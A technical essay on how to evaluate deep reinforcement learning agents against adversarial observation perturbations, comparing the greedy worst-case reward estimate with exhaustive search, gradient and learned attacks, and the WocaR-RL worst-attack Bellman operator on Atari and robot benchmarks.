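Even a perfectly trained network may not rank actions by the reward that GWC adds up. Oikarinen and colleagues clipped each reward to between −1 and 1 in training, and Q-values discount later rewards, whereas a game score is neither clipped nor discounted. With γ = 0.99, losing 2 points 100 steps from now lowers a Q-value by 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.73. Losing 1 point immediately lowers it by 1. The greedy algorithm would therefore choose the immediate loss, although the later one lowers the score by twice as much.

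One check can expose such problems. Suppose that Q(s, a) were exactly the undiscounted reward that follows when the policy makes every later choice without interference, and let V(s) be the value of the policy's own choice. This choice is always in Γ, so the lowest Q-value in Γ is never above V(s). In a deterministic environment, each greedy step then satisfies

$$r_t+V(s_{t+1})=Q(s_t,a_t)\le V(s_t)$$

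Adding these inequalities over the episode cancels all the intermediate values and leaves GWC ≤ V(s₀), the nominal reward. If a measured GWC exceeds the nominal reward by more than chance would explain, the Q-values do not match the rewards being counted.

Gradient attacks that rely on a learned value function have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2020 that the strength of these attacks depends heavily on the quality of that function, and proposed training a new Q-network for the finished policy. They tested this on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, using an ordinary policy that had a reward of 4,620 without attack. An attack guided by the value network from the policy's own training left the reward at 4,589, while one guided by the new Q-network lowered it to 914. Part of this difference arose because the original network estimated only V(s), so the attack searched for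 observations that would be bad states to be in, and these need not trigger bad actions in the true state. GWC uses no gradients, but an evaluator could likewise use a separately trained Q-network for GWC's ranking.

Action probabilities are a weaker guide to harm than Q-values. Suppose Γ contains three actions that earn 10, 0 and 9, and a policy gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The greedy algorithm takes the least probable action and reports 9, missing the action that earns 0. The policy can still play well, because good play depends mainly on giving the best action a high probability and much less on ranking the others correctly.

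### Random environments and random policies

In a random environment, R_wc is an expected reward, and a single greedy run gives one sample of the greedy rule's reward. Averaging many runs estimates the rule's expected reward, which can be above or below R_wc for the same reasons as before.

AWC is harder to interpret because its algorithm tries each action once and observes a single random outcome. Suppose there are ten possible action sequences, and each ends in a separate fair coin toss for 0 or 10 points. The expected reward is 5 whatever the attacker does, but the search returns the lowest of ten tosses, which is 0 about 99.9% of the time. That 0 is due to chance rather than a successful attack. If Γ allows only one sequence, the search returns a single toss, which is 10 half the time and therefore above R_wc. A separate greedy run can also score below AWC by chance.

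If the environment is a program, an evaluator can make each run deterministic by fixing its random numbers in advance. AWC is then the lowest reward possible with those numbers, and its average over many sets of numbers cannot be above R_wc. But this average can be far too low, because the attacker chooses actions as if it knew all the future random events. In the example with ten coin tosses, the average would be about 0.01 instead of 5.

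The calculation fits a policy that always takes its most probable action, because Γ contains only the actions that could become the most probable. A policy that draws its actions at random also takes less probable ones, so AWC is no longer a certificate for it. Suppose a policy takes one action with probability 0.9 and earns 10, and otherwise takes another and earns 0. If the radius is so small that these probabilities barely change, Γ contains only the first action. GWC and AWC are then both 10, although the policy earns only 9 on average even without an attack.

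### Continuous actions

GWC also requires a finite list of actions. Atari games have at most 18, but a robot's motors can apply any torque within a range. The policy network for a robot usually outputs the torques directly, so there are no separate action scores for forming Γ and no list of Q-values to search for the lowest. On simulated robots, Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured the reward under attacks.

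The bounds still work when applied to the policy network, where they give a range for each torque that contains every value an attacker can cause. In WocaR-RL, Liang and colleagues use 50 steps of gradient descent to search such ranges for the action to which a separately learned network assigns the lowest value. A greedy run could choose its actions in the same way, using a network that estimates nominal Q-values. This would add a further error, because gradient descent can stop at an action that does not have the lowest value in the range. An exact AWC cannot be computed by trying every action, because a single step has infinitely many.

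## How well the greedy estimate has matched attacks and exhaustive search

Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with AWC in one experiment, on the Atari game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road and gets a point for each crossing. They tested RADIAL-DQN, a DQN they had trained at a radius of 1/255 with their own method, RADIAL. RADIAL adds a penalty in training when the computed Q-value bounds of a worse action overlap those of a better one, which directly shrinks Γ.

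### Exhaustive search on Freeway

The experiment covered only the first 80 steps of the game, with 20 runs at each of five radii. The score recorded whether the agent won its first point. GWC is the share of episodes in which the greedy run wins that point, and AWC is the share in which every action sequence drawn from Γ wins it.

The greedy worst-case reward (GWC) matched the exhaustive search result in all 60 episodes at radii of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, and in 37 of 40 at 1.3 and 1.4. In the other three, GWC was too high because the greedy run gained the point when some other sequence would have missed it.

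These radii are multiples of 1/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 1.0 on that scale would let the attacker replace the whole screen. The length, which the paper gives as 80 frames, is probably 80 agent steps. Scoring a point requires a crossing, which takes about 240 frames, since a game lasts a little over two minutes at 60 frames a second and the best agents score 34. Eighty frames would be too short for that, but 80 steps last 320 frames because the agent chooses an action every four frames.

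Agreement in 97 of 100 episodes is weaker evidence than it looks, because in many of these episodes GWC and AWC could hardly have differed. At 1/255, the bounds certify 99.8% of the agent's decisions in full games. If the uncertified decisions were spread evenly, about 85% of 80-step episodes would contain none. Those episodes allow only one action sequence, so GWC must equal AWC. The two must also agree whenever the greedy run fails to win the point, since AWC cannot be higher than GWC. At larger radii, more episodes have real choices, but exhaustive search can finish only if the choices are few enough. Any test against exhaustive search therefore favours agents and horizons that give the greedy algorithm few choices.

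Freeway also suits a greedy attacker because the chicken can go forward, go back or wait, and losing ground immediately lowers the expected reward. A game in which a harmless-looking move leads to a trap much later would be a harder test. The three overestimates show that greedy choice can fail even in Freeway, but a test of one agent on one crossing in one game is too narrow to establish how often it fails elsewhere.

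The experiment also leaves false inclusions untested, because AWC uses the same sets Γ as GWC.

### Scores on full games

For full games, Oikarinen and colleagues could compare GWC only with attacks. The table gives their scores for some of the agents, averaged over 20 runs. A3C is a training method whose network outputs action probabilities. SA-DQN is the robust DQN of Zhang and colleagues, and the RADIAL agents come from Oikarinen and colleagues. GWC and ACR were computed at ε = 1/255.

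| Game | Agent | Nominal | PGD, 1/255 | GWC | ACR | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | Standard DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | Standard A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 0 | 0 | 350 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 0.602 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 0.994 | 23,820 |
| Pong | Standard A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 | 0 | −17.85 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1.000 | −19.75 |
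| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0.894 | 21 |
| Pong | RADIAL-A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0.755 | 21 |
| BankHeist | Standard A3C | 1,109 | 1,102.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 115 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237 | 1,196.5 | 0.976 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 | 0.981 | 1,182.5 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-A3C | 1,036.5 | 975 | 851.5 | 0.718 | 712 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1.000 | 27.65 |
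| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.25 | 0.998 | 29.1 |

GWC and PGD agree best when a policy is either very fragile or almost fully certified. The rewards of standard DQNs collapse under PGD in all four games, and their GWC scores are at or near the lowest possible. When the bounds certify nearly every decision, both scores stay near the nominal reward. GWC adds little in either case, because the collapse is already evident from PGD in the first, and a high ACR already means the attacker has few choices in the second.

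The greedy estimate adds more information for RADIAL-A3C on Pong. The bounds allow more than one action at almost a quarter of its decisions, and ACR alone can't show whether this lowers the reward. The greedy run takes the least probable allowed action at each of these decisions and still wins 21 to 0. A different sequence of actions might lower the score more, but the agent evidently recovers from many forced errors.

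The greedy estimate differs most from the reward under PGD attack for SA-DQN on RoadRunner and for the standard A3C agents. SA-DQN keeps 97% of its nominal reward under PGD but has a GWC of 0. Standard A3C on Pong wins every point under PGD but loses every point in the greedy run.

### Loose bounds or a weak attack

Either loose bounds or a weak attack could produce these gaps. If the bounds are loose, the greedy run takes actions that no perturbation can trigger, and R_wc may be close to the PGD score. If the attack is weak, a stronger attack could cause most of the reward loss that GWC indicates.

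Loose bounds probably explain standard A3C's low GWC on Pong. Nothing in its training kept the bounds tight, and they certify none of its decisions. If Γ contained every action at every state, GWC would be the score of an agent that always takes its least probable action. Any competent Pong agent would lose 21 to 0 if it played that way, however stable its network. PGD also does not lower this agent's score at a radius of 3/255, three times the radius used for GWC.

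The other cases are less clear. PGD at 3/255 lowers standard A3C's reward to 534.5 on BankHeist and 3,025 on RoadRunner, and lowers SA-DQN's reward on RoadRunner to 20,170. Agents this vulnerable at 3/255 may well be vulnerable to a better attack at 1/255. However, Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN with tighter bounds than plain interval bounds, so interval bounds may be looser on SA-DQN than on RADIAL-DQN, which was trained with them.

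Li and colleagues retrained SA-DQN and tested it on RoadRunner over 50 episodes. It earned 44,960 under PGD and 45,226 under MinBest, another gradient attack. These scores confirm that PGD does little damage at 1/255, but they are poor evidence that no attack would do more, because neither attack accounts for how much reward the agent loses when its action changes.

An unsuitable attack can make a fragile agent look robust. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) demonstrates this with its own agent, S-DQN, which adds random noise to many copies of the screen, cleans each copy with a second network, and takes the action chosen for the most copies. With ε = 0.05, about 13/255, ordinary PGD lowered S-DQN's Freeway score only from 34.0 to 32.0. Adding the same kind of noise while computing the attack's gradient lowered the score to 6.6. On RoadRunner, the agent earned 47,480 without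 attack, 17,740 under ordinary PGD and 0 under the adapted version. A high score under PGD therefore can't by itself prove GWC wrong, though these results don't show that PGD underestimates the danger to SA-DQN, which uses no such noise.

An evaluator could test the greedy estimate directly by trying to carry out the greedy run. At each step where the greedy action differs from the action the policy would take without perturbation, the evaluator searches for a perturbation within ε that makes the policy take the greedy action. If the search succeeds every time, the greedy run is a real attack and PGD was too weak.

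If the search fails at some step, the perturbation may not exist or the search may have missed it. An exact solver could tell which, though it needs so much computation that it may be practical at only a few states. If the solver proves that no perturbation works, the evaluator removes the action from Γ and continues with the lowest-valued action left. In a deterministic environment, a run gives a valid upper bound on R_wc if a perturbation has been confirmed for every action in it. If that run's reward is close to SA-DQN's 44,300, false inclusions caused the zero. R_wc could still be lower, because the run still chooses actions greedily.

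*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes an attack that uses PGD to push the policy towards a chosen target action and searches over the targets for the one with the lowest Q-value. A low score for SA-DQN under this attack would support GWC, but a high score would be less conclusive because the search can miss perturbations.

Recomputing GWC with tighter bounds would be easier but would not always give an answer. If the tighter bounds certified every decision in SA-DQN's normal runs, they would prove that no attack within 1/255 changes its score. If they only shrank Γ, GWC could rise or fall, and a GWC that stayed at 0 would be consistent with both explanations.

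### A greedy estimate above the nominal reward

RADIAL-DQN's greedy worst-case reward (GWC) on RoadRunner is 45,770, which is higher than its nominal reward of 44,495. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the agent does better when the algorithm picks the worst action available.

Chance is enough to explain this. Oikarinen and colleagues give the two scores as 45,770 ± 1,622 and 44,495 ± 1,165. They call the ± figures standard deviations, but at least some must be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average. For example, their standard DQN scores −20.85 ± 0.08 on Pong at 5/255. Pong scores are whole numbers, so 20 games with this average have a standard deviation of at least 0.36, and therefore a standard error of at least 0.36/√20 ≈ 0.08.

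If the RoadRunner figures are also standard errors, the difference of 1,275 points has a standard error of about 2,000, assuming independent runs, so it could easily arise by chance even if the two expected rewards were equal. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), a RADIAL-DQN agent earned 46,224 ± 1,133 on RoadRunner without attack, which is higher than the GWC that looked too high, and 45,990 ± 1,112 under PGD.

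Another possible explanation is that the policy plays suboptimally. The Q-network makes errors, so the action it values least may sometimes be better than the one it chooses. Nie and colleagues similarly suggest that some agents score higher under attack because ordinary training leaves policies suboptimal and perturbations may lead them to more rewarding play. In one of their examples, the reward of a RADIAL agent on CoinRun, a platform game, rose from 7.12 ± 0.14 to 7.34 ± 0.14 at 5/255, though this difference could also be due to chance.

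To tell the explanations apart, an evaluator could compare pairs of nominal and greedy runs that start from the same random conditions. The greedy run can depart from normal play at only about 0.6% of the decisions in RADIAL-DQN's normal runs, so many pairs might be identical for long stretches, and the remaining differences would be easier to interpret. If the greedy runs still earned more over many pairs, that would mean the Q-values rank some actions wrongly. The safest reading of the published scores is that the greedy run caused no measurable loss.

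### Is GWC a better guide than the certification rate?

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that GWC reflects robustness better than ACR does. The Freeway results appear to support this. SA-DQN has the higher ACR, 1.000 against 0.998, but RADIAL-DQN has the higher GWC and earns more reward under PGD attacks at every radius tested. An earlier version of RADIAL-DQN is an even clearer example, with an ACR of 1.000 but a GWC of only 21.75.

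But the nominal rewards put these three agents in the same order: 33.2 for RADIAL-DQN, 30 for SA-DQN and 21.75 for the earlier version. Each agent's GWC is within 0.05 points of its nominal reward. GWC ranks the agents correctly because it includes how well they play, which ACR was not designed to measure. A reader with both ACR and the nominal reward would reach the same ranking.

BankHeist is a better test because SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN have nearly equal ACRs there, 0.976 and 0.981. The greedy run lowers SA-DQN's reward by about 41 points and RADIAL-DQN's by only 5, a gap that is probably not due to chance. GWC therefore adds information about the decisions that the bounds do not certify. An attacker may not be able to exploit the difference, since PGD at 1/255 lowers SA-DQN's reward by less than one point and does not lower RADIAL-DQN's.

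On Pong, SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and RADIAL-A3C all have the maximum GWC of 21 at 1/255, so GWC can't separate them. Their scores differ only under PGD at 5/255, where SA-DQN falls to −19.75 and both RADIAL agents still score 21. SA-DQN has the highest ACR at 1/255, which would suggest the reverse order, but neither GWC nor ACR at 1/255 is a prediction for a radius five times as large. At 1/255, SA-DQN's ACR of 1.000 is the strongest result of the three because it proves that no attack can change the visited runs.

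GWC also can't show how much more stable one agent is than another when it's 0 for both. On RoadRunner, standard A3C and SA-DQN both have a GWC of 0, but their ACRs are 0 and 0.602, and their rewards under PGD at 3/255 are 3,025 and 20,170.

GWC is therefore most useful alongside ACR and the nominal reward. ACR shows how many decisions the bounds leave uncertified, and GWC gives one estimate of how much reward the policy could lose through those decisions.

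### Which measures later papers use

GWC has not become a standard measure. Even Oikarinen and colleagues report it only for Atari, and they report rewards under PGD attacks for Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels.

Li and colleagues evaluate their method, CAR-DQN, by its reward under PGD, its reward under MinBest, and its ACR. They use RADIAL-DQN as a baseline but don't explain why they leave out GWC. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* uses the same three measures. Nie and colleagues reprint the nominal rewards, PGD rewards and ACRs of several agents from Oikarinen and colleagues, but not the GWC scores. They describe reward under PGD as widely used in earlier work, but they don't explain why they omit GWC.

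One plausible reason is that GWC is not very informative for agents whose training did not tighten the bounds. The PGD-trained version of CAR-DQN earned 49,700 on RoadRunner without attack, 43,286 under PGD and 48,908 under MinBest, but its ACR was 0. GWC might therefore be very low whether or not the agent is fragile. Attack rewards are more informative for such agents, but they depend on which attack is used. PGD reduced this agent's reward more than MinBest did, while on Freeway MinBest was the stronger attack against a PGD-trained SA-DQN, which scored 21.1 under MinBest and 23.4 under PGD.

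Some papers therefore run several attacks and report the lowest reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) does this with a 30-step PGD attack and three variants of a faster gradient attack. One variant tries several random starting points and keeps the perturbation with the lowest estimated Q-value, which is similar to GWC but uses real perturbations. The target radii are much larger than 1/255, up to 25/255 on Pong. Interval bounds widen with the radius, so at 25/255 they might put almost every action in Γ.

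Liang and colleagues also report attack rewards for their WocaR-RL agents, including rewards under the learned attacker PA-AD.

Other work has moved towards proving bounds on reward. Sun, Gao and Weng (a co-author of both the RADIAL paper and *Breaking the Barrier*) report rewards under PGD and PA-AD, along with certified lower bounds, for smoothed agents. Their comparison of methods lists RADIAL as having no lower bound on reward, which is consistent with GWC being only an estimate. *CAMP in the Odyssey* also combines certified returns with attack tests.

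*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) proves lower bounds on a risk-sensitive measure of total reward. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) compares agents by their performance under attack. *TCRL* (2026) builds a set much like Γ from network bounds, but uses it in a Bellman equation for a worst-case cost instead of in a greedy rollout.

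## Why the greedy estimate needs a running environment

The GWC algorithm needs only the network and the current observation to choose an action. It then needs the environment to return the reward and the next state. All later rewards depend on that state, and the algorithm needs it to compute the next Γ.

### What a log of nominal play leaves out

A log of nominal play contains what followed the policy's own choices, but not what would have followed the other actions in Γ. In the earlier three-action game, the policy always takes A, so every logged episode ends after one step with 10 points. The greedy algorithm takes B, and no nominal episode contains the reward for B.

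A log of nominal play can replace the environment only until the greedy run departs from it. A DQN's own choice has the highest Q-value, so the two runs diverge at the first state where Γ contains a second action. On RoadRunner, the bounds certify 99.4% of RADIAL-DQN's decisions and 60.2% of SA-DQN's. If the uncertified decisions came at random, the first would be, on average, the 167th decision for RADIAL-DQN and the second or third for SA-DQN. The rest of the logged episode can't be used to compute the greedy estimate. If the bounds certify every decision and the environment is deterministic, the two runs are identical, and GWC is the nominal reward in the log.

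Training logs contain some other actions because the training program sometimes acts at random to explore. If it does so at 5% of decisions and has six actions to choose from, each action that the policy doesn't prefer appears less than 1% of the time. If a greedy run contains ten forced actions, the chance that a given training episode contains all ten at the right moments is below 1 in 10²⁰. Methods that learn from stored transitions avoid this problem by combining pieces of many episodes.

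Q-values can partly replace the missing outcomes. The lowest Q-value in Γ estimates the result of a single forced action without new steps, but it leaves out later attacks. To find the damage from forcing C and then E in the three-action game, the algorithm needs the state that C leads to, which is not in the log. Adding up the losses from single forced actions at every logged state doesn't work either, because the policy reached the later states without interference.

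### Drift into unfamiliar states

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, describe an agent that can cross a deep valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. With clear vision it may prefer the narrow bridge, but in fog the wide one may be better. A log of clear-weather crossings would contain no falls from the narrow bridge and no record of what happens when an agent has one foot over the edge.

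Forced actions can take a policy far from its usual states, because each action starts from the state the last one led to. An ordinary policy for the simulated robot Ant earns a reward of 5,687 without attack. The strongest attack of 2020 reduced this to 268, and the learned attacker that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021 reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards. PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues, reduced it to −2,580. A log of this policy walking forwards would contain few or no states in which the robot walks steadily backwards.

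Drift also changes how much an attacker can do. Suppose Γ contains a second action at one in 100 familiar states but at half of unfamiliar ones. In a nominal log of 1,000 decisions, an evaluator would find about ten that an attacker might change. If the first forced action comes at the 100th decision and the policy never gets back to familiar states, the attacker might change about 450 of the remaining 900. Liang and colleagues object similarly to methods that certify each action separately, because an action that looks safe now can lead to a state where the policy is extremely vulnerable.

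A greedy run visits these unfamiliar states and collects the environment's real rewards there. The Q-network may be badly wrong about these states, but its errors affect only which action the run takes next, not the reward recorded for each action. These real rewards are the main benefit of live interaction, though it provides them only along the path of the greedy run.

### The cost of GWC and of exhaustive search

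Suppose an evaluator tests a policy at five radii, with 20 episodes of 2,000 decisions at each. This takes 200,000 environment steps. On an Atari game with four frames per decision, that is about 3.7 hours of play at normal speed, though an emulator can run much faster. Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL-DQN for 10.5 million steps, including 6 million of standard training, so the test would add about 2% to the number of steps. Halving the standard error of the average at each radius would take four times as many episodes.

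The result holds only for the policy tested. Changing the weights can alter both Γ and the order of the Q-values, so that the greedy run follows a different trajectory. The old transitions still correctly record how the environment behaves, but their total reward is not the GWC of the new policy.

Exhaustive search takes far more steps. With three possible actions at each of 20 decisions, instead of the two in the earlier example, there are about 3.5 billion sequences, and the search takes about 5.2 billion steps. At 10,000 steps a second, searching from one starting state would take about six days.

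The search also has to restore a state exactly before it can try a second action there. This requires saving the simulator's whole memory, including its random-number generator if it has one, because a single frame of Pong, for example, doesn't show the ball's speed. With a deterministic simulator that can only restart from the beginning, the search would have to replay every sequence in full, which takes about 70 billion steps. GWC never has to restore an earlier state, so it needs only an ordinary reset between episodes.

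### The cost of learned attackers

A learned attacker needs to run the environment for longer than GWC does because it learns by trial and error which perturbations do harm. In their Atari experiments, Sun and colleagues trained each PA-AD attacker for about as many frames as the policy it attacked. They used 5 million frames for attackers against DQNs trained for 6 million, and 10 million for attackers against A2C policies trained for 10 million.

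If each decision covers four frames, 5 million frames are 1.25 million decisions. Training a separate attacker for each of five radii would take 6.25 million decisions, about 31 times as many as the GWC test above, but it would produce results from actual attacks.

Training one attacker is often not enough, because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers against each robot policy and reported the lowest reward. Sun and colleagues used the best of 50 on the same robots, and Liang and colleagues trained 100 for each type of learned attack. Zhang and colleagues used 2 million steps to train an ordinary policy for three of their four robots. If each attacker took as many, 100 attackers would take 200 million steps, and measuring each attacker's effect over 50 episodes of 1,000 steps would take another 5 million.

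Learned attackers have one practical advantage over GWC. The attacker of Zhang and colleagues treats the policy as a black box, whereas GWC needs the policy's weights to compute its bounds.

Including the attacker in training further increases the number of environment steps needed. Zhang and colleagues proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which alternates between improving the policy against the current attacker and improving the attacker against the current policy. They trained for 5 million steps on three robots, compared with 2 million for ordinary training. On Ant, both methods used 10 million. Nakanishi and colleagues say the alternation effectively doubles the number of samples needed.

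The attacker can't simply reuse old experience, because the policy is part of its environment. The attacker records a perturbation and what followed, but after the policy is updated, the same perturbation may trigger a different action. A record of the action itself, with the reward and next state, remains valid after the update. WocaR-RL uses such records to estimate the worst case. On the robot Hopper, Liang and colleagues trained it for 2 million steps in 2.3 hours, compared with 5 million steps in 5.6 hours for ATLA. Training an attacker doesn't account for all of this difference, since the robot version of RADIAL trains no attacker and still took 4 million steps.

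### Where the dependence matters

The need for a running environment hardly matters when the evaluator has a fast simulator and can reset it at will. The 200,000 steps in the example take 200 seconds at 1,000 decisions a second, so avoiding those steps is a poor reason to prefer an offline bound for a finished Atari policy.

The need for a running environment matters much more inside a training loop. During RADIAL training, Oikarinen and colleagues updated the network after every eight steps. Checking robustness with even one greedy episode of 2,000 decisions per update would have taken 250 times as many steps as the training itself. Running the full 200,000-step test once every 100,000 training steps would be more practical but would still triple the total number of steps. A GWC score computed this rarely can't guide individual updates.

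On a physical robot, falls are a bigger problem than the number of steps. At 50 decisions a second, 200,000 decisions take just over an hour, but they span 100 episodes in which the algorithm keeps sending the robot low-valued actions. The test detects a fragile policy by making the robot fall, up to 100 times.

Lütjens and colleagues steered a simulated vehicle past a pedestrian. On a real street, a greedy run could steer such a vehicle at the pedestrian whenever the bounds left that heading in Γ. Because the bounds may be loose, Γ may include headings that no attacker could induce, and the test could then cause a collision that no attacker could have caused.

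Stopping the run before the damage occurs leaves the score incomplete. Suppose a robot can earn 1 point at each of 1,000 steps and never loses points. If an operator stops it after 300 steps, when it has 300 points, the full run would have earned between 300 and 1,000. Counting the stop as a total failure gives 300, which is too low if the robot would have recovered. Assuming it would have recovered gives 1,000, which removes the failure the test was meant to find.

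A policy that recommends drug doses cannot be tested on patients with a greedy run, because the run would give them whichever dose within the bounds is most harmful by the policy's own estimate. Hospital records cannot supply the missing outcomes, since they contain only the effects of doses that doctors actually gave. The same problem arises with any system that an evaluator knows only through its logs, such as a factory process that has to stay in production. Learned attackers don't help in these settings, because training them takes many more failures than the greedy estimate does.

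### Errors in the simulator

Testing a policy in a simulator gives its GWC in the simulator, and a simulator that is accurate for nominal play can still be badly wrong for a greedy run. Suppose a robot falls when it tilts by 10 degrees, and each forced action adds 1 degree in reality but 0.9 degrees in the simulator. In nominal play the robot corrects itself and never tilts by more than 2 degrees, so the simulator is off by at most 0.2 degrees. After ten forced actions in a row, the real robot has fallen, while the simulated one is at 9 degrees and still earning reward. An error in the other direction would make the simulated robot fall when the real one would not.

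Small errors can also build up over a long episode in a random environment. Suppose that from any given state and action, the simulator's outcome can be matched with the real one except with probability η. Over T steps, the chance that the two runs differ anywhere is then at most

$$1-(1-\eta)^T$$

With η = 0.001 and T = 1,000, this is 63%. If an episode can earn between 0 and 1,000 points, the same greedy rule's expected reward could differ by up to about 630 points between the simulator and the real environment. The actual difference may be much smaller, but this limit applies only if η holds at the states the greedy run visits. Engineers usually check a simulator against normal operation, so they may know least about its accuracy at those states.

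A simulator's observations can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that noise in real sensors contributes to the "reality gap", in which an agent that works in simulation fails in the real world. Such differences also affect which actions GWC chooses, because it computes its bounds around the observation it receives. The bounds may certify one action on a clean simulated image but leave two actions in Γ on the corresponding camera image. Even AWC is then a certified lower bound only for the simulator.

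An evaluator could check part of this on the real machine by forcing one mild action at a time, letting the policy recover, and comparing the path with the simulator's prediction. This would expose an error like the one in the tilt example at 1 degree, long before a fall. The check can't test the states the robot reaches only after many forced actions, which matter most for the worst case.

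## Learning a worst-case value from stored transitions

A greedy run must execute each forced action in the environment. WocaR-RL, by Liang and colleagues, instead uses stored transitions to estimate the reward a policy would collect if an attacker interfered at every later step.

### The worst-attack Bellman operator

A Bellman operator takes a table of Q-values and updates each one to the next reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Where ordinary Q-learning uses the highest Q-value at the next state, Liang and colleagues use the lowest among the actions an attacker can force there:

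$$(\underline{\mathcal T}Q)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in F(s')}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The set F(s′) contains every action that the policy takes at some observation within ε of s′. The formula fixes the first action, a, and the attack starts at the next state. The value of a state s where the attacker is already active is the lowest Q(s, a) over actions a in F(s).

The formula depends on the policy only through F. If no attacker can change the policy's action at any state, F(s′) contains only the policy's own action, and the formula gives the nominal Q-values.

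### Why repeated updates converge

Take two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, that differ by at most d at any state and action. If b is the action in F(s′) with the lowest value in Q₂, then

$$\min_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\le Q_1(s',b)\le Q_2(s',b)+d=\min_{a'}Q_2(s',a')+d$$

Swapping the tables gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the two minima differ by at most d. The rewards are the same in both updates and cancel. Averaging over next states cannot make the largest difference bigger, and γ multiplies what is left:

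$$\|\underline{\mathcal T}Q_1-\underline{\mathcal T}Q_2\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|Q_1-Q_2\|_\infty$$

Here ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute difference over all states and actions. Such an operator is called a contraction. Applying it repeatedly brings every starting table closer to the same fixed point, the one table that the operator leaves unchanged. With γ = 0.99, 459 applications reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size.

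The fixed point is the worst-attack value. To see this, let Q_h be the policy's Q-values under some attacker h. At each next state, h forces an action in F(s′), whose value cannot be below the minimum, so Q_h is at least as high as 𝒯Q_h everywhere. Raising the entries of a table never lowers the operator's output, so a second application preserves the order, and so does every later one:

$$Q_h\ \ge\ \underline{\mathcal T}Q_h\ \ge\ \underline{\mathcal T}^2Q_h\ \ge\ \cdots$$

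This sequence converges to the fixed point, so no attacker can push the policy's value below it. An attacker that always forces the action with the lowest fixed-point value reaches it exactly. The argument assumes that h depends only on the current state, which is sufficient because an optimal attacker needs no memory.

### A larger action set gives a lower bound

Nobody can compute F exactly for a large network, so Liang and colleagues replace it with the set Γ obtained from network bounds. The same contraction proof applies to Γ. Since Γ contains F, the minimum over Γ is no higher than the minimum over F, so each update with Γ gives values no higher than the same update with F. Repeating the updates preserves this order, so the fixed point with Γ is a lower bound on the worst-attack value.

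This makes the estimate err in the opposite direction from a learned attacker, which can miss the worst attack. Liang and colleagues note that the operator also applies when an attacker alters the action itself. In that case the set of possible actions is known, so network bounds are unnecessary.

The lower bound also holds in a random environment, where the absolute worst-case reward (AWC) is hard to interpret. In the earlier example with ten coin tosses, the operator averages each toss before taking the minimum, so it correctly returns 5 instead of a value near 0.

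### Backing up the three-action example

In the earlier three-action game, A ends the game with 10 points, B ends it with 6, and C leads to a second state where D earns 8 and E earns 0. The game has no discounting, but the updates converge because it lasts at most two steps.

At the second state, both D and E are in Γ, and the lower of their values is 0. C therefore has a value of 0 + 0 = 0, compared with its nominal value of 8. At the starting state, the values are 10, 6 and 0, so the lowest is 0. AWC is also 0, while the greedy run takes B and gives 6.

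This example shows both differences that Liang and colleagues named, GWC's "greedy strategy" and its need for "interactions with the environment". GWC compares nominal values, in which C is worth 8, whereas the Bellman update has already lowered C to 0 before comparing it with A and B. The update needs only a record that C leads to the second state and records of what D and E earn there, regardless of who took these actions or why.

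If an attacker cannot force E, the true worst case is 6, but the result is still 0. The operator removes the error caused by greedy choice, but errors from false inclusions in Γ remain.

Learning a worst-case value also avoids the repeated work in exhaustive search. Suppose a game has 20 decisions with two possible actions each, and the state depends only on how many decisions have passed and how often the attacker forced the second action. There are over a million action sequences but only 210 states where the policy must choose an action. Working backwards, the evaluator computes 420 values, one for each state and action, whereas the published AWC algorithm would take 2,097,150 steps.

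### Training the critic

Atari games have too many states for a table, so Liang and colleagues train a neural network, the worst-attack critic, to approximate the fixed point. A critic is a network that estimates the value of a policy's actions. For a batch of N stored transitions, the training loss is

$$L(\phi)=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(y_t-Q_\phi(s_t,a_t)\big)^2,\qquad y_t=r_t+\gamma\min_{a'\in\Gamma(s_{t+1})}Q_\phi(s_{t+1},a')$$

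where φ stands for the critic's weights. If the transition ended the episode, the target y_t is just r_t.

For each transition, the program uses the current policy's weights to compute the action set Γ at the recorded next state. It then takes the critic's lowest value among the actions in Γ, discounts it and adds the recorded reward. Taking the lowest value accounts for the attack, so there is no need to find a perturbation or run the policy on a perturbed state.

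The DQN version, WocaR-DQN, uses three Q-networks. One learns nominal values, a second, the critic, learns worst-attack values, and a third learns from both and chooses the actions. WocaR-DQN computes Γ from the third network because an attacker would try to mislead that one. The transitions come from a replay buffer, a store of past play that DQN training already samples in random batches.

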